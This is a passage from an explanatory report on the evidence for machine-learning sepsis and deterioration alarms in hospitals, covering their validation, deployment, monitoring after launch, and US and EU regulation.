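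The timing of the alarm turned out to matter even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, counting fewer of its predictions each time:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
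| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so much of the model's apparent skill came from treatment leakage.

The AUROC of 0.47 probably understates the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, which tends to be higher in longer records. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. The sensitivity doesn't depend on patients without sepsis, and it is low enough to be a problem on its own. The alarm sounded before staff acted for only one in five sepsis patients.

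In reply, an Epic spokesperson quoted by Becker's Hospital Review said that other organisations using different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. A randomised trial offers some support for this. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to usual care or to care in which the model's alarm also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median days alive and out of hospital in the next 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The trial was small and took place at one hospital, and the pharmacist may account for much of the benefit. Still, it is evidence that a mediocre model can help if someone is assigned to respond to its alarms.

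Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. They set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%:

| | Ann Arbor | Portland | Atlanta | Cleveland |
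|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores followed by sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Median warning before the sepsis criteria (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Median warning before staff's first order (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

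The new model performed better than the old one at every site. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same patients. The new model also performed much better when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

These figures may be too high, because the model was already sending alarms to staff. The sepsis label requires a culture and antibiotics, so when an alarm prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to be labelled as having sepsis and the alarm counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers scores that early unreliable. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

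Results at other hospitals also depend on whether each patient or each prediction counts once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new version of the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction at Tufts, in Boston.

Even a correct early warning may come later than doctors would like. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The median warning in Atlanta came 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria, about five hours after the clinicians' average choice. The comparison is rough because people reading a vignette about sepsis are already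 looking for it.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version saves lives and did not report accuracy in intensive care separately.

### Lower mortality without randomisation

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. Its developers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whose alarm came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for severity, patients whose alarm a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of 19%.

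All 6,877 patients had an alarm, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones. It does not compare hospitals that have TREWS with hospitals that lack it. A difference between fast and slow responses can appear even if the alarm does nothing. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sepsis patients have typical signs such as fever, and 10% of them die. The other 400 have unusual signs, and 20% of them die. Doctors quickly confirm 80% of the alarms for typical patients and 40% of those for unusual ones:

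| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm confirmed quickly | 640 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Alarm not confirmed quickly | 360 | 60 | 16.7% |

The death rate is 25% lower after a quick response, even though the alarm prevented no deaths. Statistical adjustment removes this bias only if the record includes whatever made some patients easier to recognise.

The TREWS result is also large enough to suggest that some of it is bias. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, found that the odds of death rose by about 4% with each hour of delay. In the TREWS data, antibiotics were ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed the alert quickly. By the 2017 estimate, that would lower the odds of death by about 7%. Closer monitoring and earlier fluids could explain part of the remaining difference.

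COMPOSER, the model that can label a patient "indeterminate", has a before-and-after study. The University of California San Diego switched it on in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before with 1,152 from the 145 days after:

| | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER | Observed after |
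|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The main reported result is a fall in mortality of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives saved. More than half of this is the rise in mortality that a statistical model estimated would otherwise have occurred, shown in the middle column. Such a rise is plausible, because the "after" period covered one winter and part of a spring. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, which is within the range of chance for this many patients.

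The antibiotic figures make the larger number hard to accept. An increase of 1.8 points means about 21 more patients got antibiotics on time. If antibiotics explained the benefit, nearly all of those patients would have had to survive because of them. Other care also improved (for example, more patients in shock got enough fluid), but 22 lives saved in five months still seems too many. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two departments.

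An alarm can also change who counts as a sepsis patient. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients and 103 die. If the alarm then leads doctors to test and treat another 110 milder cases, of whom 3 die, the death rate falls from 10.3% to 9.5% even though nobody has been saved. In San Diego, the number of sepsis patients rose 11%, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. There is no clear sign that the alarm added milder cases, because winter infections could explain the rise and the typical severity at onset did not change. However, a before-and-after study without a comparison hospital cannot rule this out.

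### Randomised trials

Random assignment removes most of these problems, because season, staffing and local habits affect both groups alike. The largest recent trial of a learned model tested CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), developed by Columbia University and its partners. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, CONCERN estimates risk every hour from how often and when nurses assess a patient, and shows the care team a green, yellow or red label.

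The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue usual care, and published the results in April 2025. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, according to Liu, who reviewed it for the website JournalFeed. The risk of death at any given moment in hospital was 35.6% lower in the CONCERN units. AMIA, the American association for medical informatics, reports that stays were also more than half a day shorter on average and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

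*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's 2021 protocol, lists fewer unplanned transfers to intensive care among the trial's aims. The trial instead found about 25% more. Moving patients there sooner may be how CONCERN saves lives, but a hospital adopting it would need ICU beds for them.

A 35.6% reduction is very large for a coloured label and should be treated with caution. Staff knew which units had the system. The trial counted only deaths in hospital, so it would have missed patients who went home earlier and died there. It also randomised 74 units rather than 60,893 individual patients, which makes an imbalance between the two groups more likely.

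CONCERN also complicates the criticism of Epic's first model, because both draw on signs that staff are already worried. Whether an alarm based on these signs is early enough depends on who receives it. It is useless to the person who is already worried, but valuable if it alerts a doctor to what a nurse has noticed.

SCREEN, a trial of electronic sepsis screening on general wards, used an alarm based on a simple rule about breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness rather than a learned model. Critical Care Reviews describes its stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the system but the starting dates are random. Among about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, the adjusted risk of death in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alarm. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, so this result depends on how well the adjustment accounted for the pandemic. If the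 result holds, much of the benefit of an alarm comes from getting staff to look again at a patient, which a simple rule can do.

Faster treatment does not always measurably improve survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies in emergency care, only three of which measured results for patients or their treatment. In a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients in the alarm group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. Only the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER reported better patient outcomes, and neither was randomised.

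There is little randomised evidence from intensive care. Shimabukuro, Barton and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of a machine learning-based severe sepsis prediction algorithm on patient survival*, randomly assigned 142 patients. Six of 67 died in the algorithm group, compared with 16 of 75 in the other group. A few deaths either way would change that result substantially, and the company that sold the algorithm employed some of the researchers.

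*Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found six studies from 2012 to 2024, most of them single-centre studies of patients on ventilators. Three were randomised and three reported better outcomes. The largest had 2,536 patients.

| System | Where it ran | Comparison | What the study tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 with pharmacist | Emergency department | Patients assigned at random | Alarm to days alive and out of hospital |
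| Epic, version 2 | Emergency departments and inpatient units | None | Accuracy and timing of the alarm |
| TREWS | Five hospitals, all departments combined | Fast and slow responses | Response to survival |
| COMPOSER | Two emergency departments | Before and after | Alarm to survival |
| CONCERN | Inpatient units, including general wards | Units assigned at random | Alarm to survival |
| SCREEN (simple rule) | General wards | Random starting dates | Alarm to survival |
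| 2017 sepsis algorithm | Intensive care | Patients assigned at random | Alarm to survival |

Results from wards may not apply to intensive care. A ward nurse may see a patient every few hours, so an alarm can reveal something nobody has noticed. An ICU nurse looks after one or two patients and already has a monitor that sounds when blood pressure falls, so a model's alarm is less likely to reveal something new.

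More ward trials are planned. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes the plan for VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial that compares a learned model with conventional warning scores. The researchers will also record what staff do after an alarm, such as calling a critical-care specialist or changing antibiotics. If the trial finds no benefit, these records should help identify which step failed.

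### Ignored alarms and misplaced trust

Staff who get many false alarms learn to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. At one American health system in 2023, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alarms, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). Nurses in San Diego received far fewer alarms from COMPOSER, at 1.65 per nurse per month. They closed only 5.9% of them without responding, and more than half the time they replied that they would notify a doctor immediately.

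*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians at the TREWS hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alarms, 53% of them within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alarms they evaluated, whereas similar hospitals had found that fewer than 20% of alarms from older rule-based systems were correct. The rate was higher partly because the developers, at the clinicians' request, set TREWS to sound an alarm only after a sign of organ damage. Waiting for this sign makes an alarm easier to believe but leaves less time to act on it.

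These response rates measure different actions, and clicking a button takes less work than evaluating a patient. None proves that staff were right to respond or not to respond. A nurse who dismisses an alarm may be tired of false ones, or may have just examined the patient and found nothing wrong.

Clinicians can also make the opposite error of trusting a model that is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease as possible causes. Some cases came with the output of an ordinary model, and others with the output of a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

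| | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model did about four times as much harm as the ordinary one did good. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model. They made no significant difference, even though they highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have helped clinicians to spot the bias.

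In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients shown on a screen. Seeing a dose suggested by a model changed their prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation had no further effect. The doctors who said they found the explanations useful were not the ones whose doses had changed most, so a hospital can't find out how much its doctors rely on a model by asking them.

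Both experiments used cases on a screen, where doctors couldn't examine the patient and mistakes had no consequences. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, or less careful during a night shift. The experiments also tested diagnosis and dosing, whereas a sepsis alarm only prompts staff to check the patient. The alarm's main danger is unnecessary antibiotics, which can damage the kidneys and promote resistant bacteria.

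The COMPOSER study followed only patients with sepsis, so it could not detect harm from false alarms. CONCERN and SCREEN counted everyone on the unit, so deaths caused by false alarms would have reduced the reported benefit. This is another reason to give those trials more weight.

### Published models and models in use

Very few published ICU models are tested in studies like these. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found 572 studies of models that warn of deterioration, only 84 of which included a test at another hospital. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched the wider literature on adult acute care up to May 2026 and also found that few models had been studied for their effect on care when clinicians used them. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*,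 an editorial on COMPOSER, calls this gap the "AI chasm" and adds that few of the models tested in randomised trials have brought a meaningful benefit.

Researchers have published hundreds of ICU models, but hospitals use only a handful, and even fewer have been through a rigorous trial. Whether foundation models will close this gap is disputed. Moffett and Weissman (2026) argue that they will not, in *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (*Critical Care Medicine*). They accept that a foundation model might be more accurate and work at more hospitals, but in their view it would not remove the main obstacles.

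Developers can answer that poor performance at new hospitals is one of the obstacles to clinical use. If ICareFM's results in Stuttgart hold elsewhere, a small hospital could have a good model without building one. One model that handles many predictions would also take less work to install and check than a separate model for each. Staff should also find a model with fewer false alarms easier to trust, so better accuracy can improve what happens after a prediction as well as the prediction itself.

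The second version of Epic's sepsis model was clearly more accurate than the first, but at a sensitivity of 60%, at least 74% of the visits it flagged did not involve sepsis. By 2018, the model was easy to install because it came with software that hospitals already owned. Hundreds of hospitals then used it for years, despite its weak performance, before anyone outside Epic published a large test of it. Epic could distribute its newer generative event models just as easily.

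Moffett and Weissman are right about the present evidence, since ICareFM's published results measure accuracy on past records, not whether patients did better. A fair test would keep the alarm's wording, recipients and expected response the same, and randomly assign ICUs to a foundation model, an older model or a simple rule like the one in SCREEN. If patients in the foundation-model ICUs did no better than those in the simple-rule ICUs, the model's extra accuracy would not be worth paying for.

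## Requirements before and after deployment

Before staff see any alarms, a hospital can do much of the independent testing that Epic's first sepsis model lacked for years. Before seeing any results, it should write down which ones would make it stop, because a poor result is easy to excuse afterwards.

| Step | What to measure | What should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| State the use and the user | Which patients, which event, how far ahead, who gets the alarm and what they do next | Nobody can name an action that staff are not already taking |
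| Validate on local records | Sensitivity before staff acted, share of alarms that are correct, calibration, errors in each patient group | The model does no better than the score or rule already in use |
| Run silently | The same figures on live patients, plus delays and missing inputs | Live accuracy is well below accuracy on past records |
| Set the threshold | Alarms per day and events caught at each threshold | At a workload staff can manage, the model misses too many events |
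| Run a staged trial | Response times, treatments, deaths, harm to patients who never had the event | Care does not improve, or unnecessary treatment rises without a benefit |
| Test the fallback | What staff see when data stop arriving | The screen still shows a reassuring score |

### From past records to live patients

A usable statement of purpose might be "For adults in the general ICU, predict septic shock within eight hours and alert the charge nurse, who examines the patient within 15 minutes." This statement determines which patients and hours count in every later test.

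For local validation, the hospital runs the model on a year or two of its own records and counts only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate. That restriction removed most of the old Epic model's apparent sensitivity in Michigan. The records must also contain enough events to estimate sensitivity precisely. If the model catches 80 of 100 events, its true sensitivity probably lies between 71% and 87%, but if it catches 16 of 20, the range is 58% to 92%, which is too wide to support a decision.

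In a silent trial, the model scores live patients but staff never see the scores. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this phase has had less attention than model development or formal clinical studies. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, wants hospitals to follow international guidelines when they run such trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

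Running a model silently on live data exposes faults that tests on past records miss. If charted values reach the system 40 minutes late, a model that seems to warn an hour ahead in archived data gives only 20 minutes' warning at the bedside. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) adds that hospitals can use the silent period to choose thresholds and check that the system fits into staff's work.

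The silent period has to last until enough events have occurred. A 20-bed unit with 1.6 events a day takes about two months to record 100 events, and one with 0.4 a day takes more than eight months.

### A threshold that staff can handle

In theory, the threshold depends on how much an alarm helps and how much a false one costs. If checking a patient who is about to deteriorate brings a benefit B, and checking anyone else costs C, an alarm is worthwhile when

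predicted risk > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. This works only if the model is well calibrated, and it assumes that someone has time to respond. Suppose a 100-day silent run in the 20-bed unit, with 160 events, gives these results:

| Threshold | Alarms a day | Events caught | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 144 | 14% |
| 10% | 5 | 109 | 22% |
| 20% | 2 | 67 | 34% |
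| 40% | 0.5 | 25 | 50% |

If staff have time for only two extra examinations a day, the threshold has to be 20%, and the model misses more than half of the events. Lowering the threshold to 10% would catch 42 more events over the 100 days but require 300 more examinations, about seven per additional event. The hospital can then decide whether to pay for the extra staff time or drop the project. If it uses the 10% threshold without extra staff, nurses will probably learn to ignore the model.

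### The trial and the fallback

One hospital can rarely show that a model saves lives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group, even if it assigns patients individually. A hospital with 2,000 ICU stays a year would need more than 13 years to enroll them. It can instead join a trial with other hospitals, or introduce the model's alarm unit by unit in random order and measure earlier steps in care, such as the time to treatment. It should also count antibiotics given to patients who turn out to have no infection.

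The fallback matters because a model can fail without visible signs. If the laboratory link breaks, software that carries values forward will keep using yesterday's normal lactate, and a deteriorating patient will look stable. The system should withhold the score when important inputs are too old, and staff should know which simple score to use instead. The hospital can test this during the silent period by deliberately cutting the link.

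### Monitoring after launch

Patients, tests and treatments change after launch, so one named person should review the model regularly and have the authority to switch it off. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) set out to collect the many monitoring methods and the arguments for and against each. Four checks cover most of the possible failures.

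**Input drift** shows up soonest, because it requires no outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index:

sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the share of patients with a lactate test on their first day rises from 40% to 60%. The population stability index is then 0.2 × ln(1.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.67), or 0.16. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value above 0.1 should be investigated and one above 0.25 needs action. The index shows only that the model's inputs have changed, not whether the model has become less accurate.

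Calibration takes longer to check. If the model's predicted risks add up to 50 deaths in a quarter and 65 patients die, the excess of 15 is about twice the standard deviation expected from chance (roughly the square root of 50, or 7). That justifies a closer look, but a hospital that runs many such checks will also see some false warnings.

Measuring subgroup errors requires a year or more of data, because a unit may see only a dozen sepsis cases from a minority group in three months. Tracking alarm load requires only weekly figures for the number of alarms per nurse and the share that staff act on.

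### When a successful alarm looks like a failure

Calibration and accuracy become hard to interpret once staff act on the alarms. Suppose a unit treats 1,000 patients, 200 of them at high risk. Without an alarm, 100 of the high-risk patients and 40 of the other 800 would go into shock. The model correctly predicts risks of 50% and 5% for the two groups, and the alarm sounds when the predicted risk is above 30%. Early treatment then prevents 60 of the 100 cases in the high-risk group.

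| | Silent running | Alarm in use | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, high-risk group | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Do staff get an alarm? | No | Yes | No |
| Shock in the high-risk group | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Share of flagged patients who go into shock | 50% | 20% | nobody flagged |
| Share of shock cases flagged | 71% | 50% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

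The model has prevented 60 cases, but every measure of its accuracy has fallen. If the hospital retrains it on these records, the new version assigns such patients a 20% risk. That is below the threshold, so the alarm and early treatment stop, and 60 more patients go into shock. The AUROC does not reveal this problem. It returns to 0.80 because the new version still ranks the groups correctly.

Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with records from about 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. Retraining a model once after staff had acted on its predictions lowered its specificity by between 9% and 39%. A death-prediction model also lost specificity when trained after a kidney-injury model had gone into use. A hospital with several models therefore has to track how each affects the others' data.

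An alarm can also bias the records in the opposite direction by adding sepsis labels, as may have happened with Epic's second model. A hospital can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold a small random share of alarms and track those patients' outcomes. In the example, withholding 5% would leave 10 high-risk patients without an alarm, and about three of them would go into shock that an alarm would have prevented. This harm is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the alarm works. Ten patients are also far too few to estimate a risk precisely.

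A less drastic option is to retrain only on records from the silent period or from units that do not yet have the alarm. The alarm has not affected these records, but they go out of date.

The hospital can also log every alarm and response, then estimate the risk without treatment from the patients who were not treated after an alarm. Suppose staff ignore 40 of the 200 alarms and 20 of those patients go into shock. This gives the true risk of 50%, but only if staff ignored alarms at random. If they mostly ignored alarms for patients who looked well, the estimate will be too low. Statistical weighting can correct for differences that the record captures, but not for unrecorded ones, such as a nurse's impression of the patient.

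None of these remedies makes automatic retraining safe. Every new version should go through local validation and a silent run before it replaces the old one.

### When American law treats a model as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the agency's current guidance interprets that exemption. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

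- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of measurements.
- It works with ordinary medical information about a patient.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

FDA staff went through examples at a public briefing in March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Several are close to ICU prediction:

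| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Alarm for sepsis | Device |
| Alert for deterioration based on hourly heart rate and oxygen readings in the record | Device |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device, because there is too little time to review the basis |
| Long-term cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
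| ICU risk score that does not drive urgent decisions | Depends on the four conditions; use in an ICU does not settle it |
| Language model that gives recommendations | Can be exempt if the professional can review the basis |

The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. Nearly every model trained on clinical time series analyzes such patterns, so most ICU alarms are medical devices regardless of how urgent the decision is. A model that only helps managers plan beds falls under a separate exemption for administrative software.

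Lawyers disagree about how much FDA's January 2026 guidance changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA issued it without asking for public comment and that the commissioner presented it as a cut in unnecessary regulation. The day after issuing it, FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, and Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the package a significant shift. The package changes little in practice for ICU alarms, which FDA still treats as devices, but it loosens the rules for a single risk score that leaves time for review.

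### Authorised tools and planned updates

In April 2024, the FDA authorised the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. It combines up to 22 measurements, including blood markers of infection, into a score with four risk bands. In its developers' published study, the score had an AUROC of 0.81 at hospitals outside the training data. The tool gives a single assessment of a patient with suspected infection and does not monitor continuously.

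FDA cleared Bayesian Health's continuous sepsis monitor in May 2026, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, which carries the company's announcement. The company grew out of the research on TREWS, whose main evidence on survival compares patients whose clinicians responded quickly to alerts with those whose clinicians responded slowly. The clearance came through FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route does not normally require a trial showing that patients live longer, so a hospital should not substitute clearance for its own tests.

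A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a major change to a device, but since 2022 it has been able to get a **predetermined change control plan** approved in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their risks. For example, it could allow yearly retraining on new records if sensitivity stays above 75% in every age group. The company can then make those changes without another application, but it can't use the plan to extend an adult model to children.

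These plans make the company responsible for updates, but some changes come from hospitals, as with the local tuning of Epic's second model. A contract should therefore state who retrains the model, who tests the new version, how much notice staff get and who can restore the old one.

Companies that sell record systems also face federal transparency rules, because the health department certifies their software. Since January 2025, certified systems have had to show users 31 facts about each predictive model the vendor supplies, including its purpose, its training data and, where available, its accuracy at outside hospitals. These disclosures would have helped buyers of Epic's first model, although the rule doesn't require models to perform well. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement, so hospitals would be wise to use their contracts to require the same facts.

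### European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, prediction or treatment, and classifies it by the harm a wrong output could cause. A sepsis alarm is likely to fall into one of the higher classes, so a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess devices) has to examine it before sale. Approved devices carry the CE mark.

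The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems, including representative training data, activity logs, human oversight and measures against biased feedback from a system's own outputs. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of the official guidance, explains that a medical device is high-risk if it contains AI and needs assessment by a notified body. The maker can cover both laws in one technical file, according to the Finnish regulator's page *Using artificial intelligence in medical devices*.

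These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, set two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for uses that the AI Act lists individually, which include the triage of emergency patients.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which include medical devices.

The second date therefore applies to a commercial ICU alarm. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which may affect some public hospitals.

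The 2028 date could become irrelevant. A separate reform of device law would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties apply only if the European Commission adds them through further rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is expected to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Member states must also agree before the law changes.

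### Gaps in the rules

In the EU, a hospital that builds its own model is exempt from most device rules if no equivalent CE-marked product meets its patients' needs, according to Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR*. The AI Act's high-risk duties for devices don't apply to the model either, because no notified body is involved. The exemption will cover fewer models as more companies sell CE-marked alarms.

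American rules are less clear for models that a hospital builds but never sells. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for academic hospitals instead of treating these models as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. A middle course makes sense because a hospital knows its own patients and can switch a model off quickly, but also has a stake in its own project's success.

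General-purpose models are harder to fit into these rules. Both systems of law start from the maker's intended use, and a company that sells a language model for general writing has not declared a medical use. A doctor who pastes in a patient's measurements and asks for the risk of death may be using a model that nobody has tested for that task. Under the AI Act, a hospital that turns a general system into a high-risk one can take on the maker's duties. Foundation models such as ICareFM raise a related difficulty, because accurate predictions of circulatory failure are only weak evidence that a model will be accurate on untested tasks.

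In August, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for views on the risk assessment, testing and monitoring of generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

### The case against heavier rules

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules would delay patients' access to useful tools and reduce investment. It accepts that the rules should depend on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Some critics also say that FDA has exceeded its powers. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), they included the current chairman of the Senate health committee, who objected to conditions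 in the 2022 guidance that arguably had no basis in the statute.

European manufacturers object mainly to duplication. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, Parliament wanted a single route through device law, but the member states insisted on keeping both sets of requirements. Two reviews cost more than one and may add little safety if they examine the same risks. Large companies can absorb that cost more easily than a university hospital or a start-up, so heavier rules could leave hospitals with fewer suppliers.

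Slow approval can also make care less safe. If a hospital changes its laboratory equipment and the model needs retraining, the hospital has to use an outdated model or none until the review is finished. Strict rules for learned models might also lead hospitals to use older scores that are less accurate but receive less scrutiny.

The argument about updates is strong, and pre-approved plans are a reasonable answer to it. The argument about delay is weaker for ICU alarms, because few of them have been shown to help patients, so nobody knows how much benefit patients would lose from a delay. Requiring hospitals or vendors to publish the results of silent runs would be much cheaper than requiring a randomised trial for every model. A careful hospital needs those results anyway, and other hospitals could use them when deciding what to buy.
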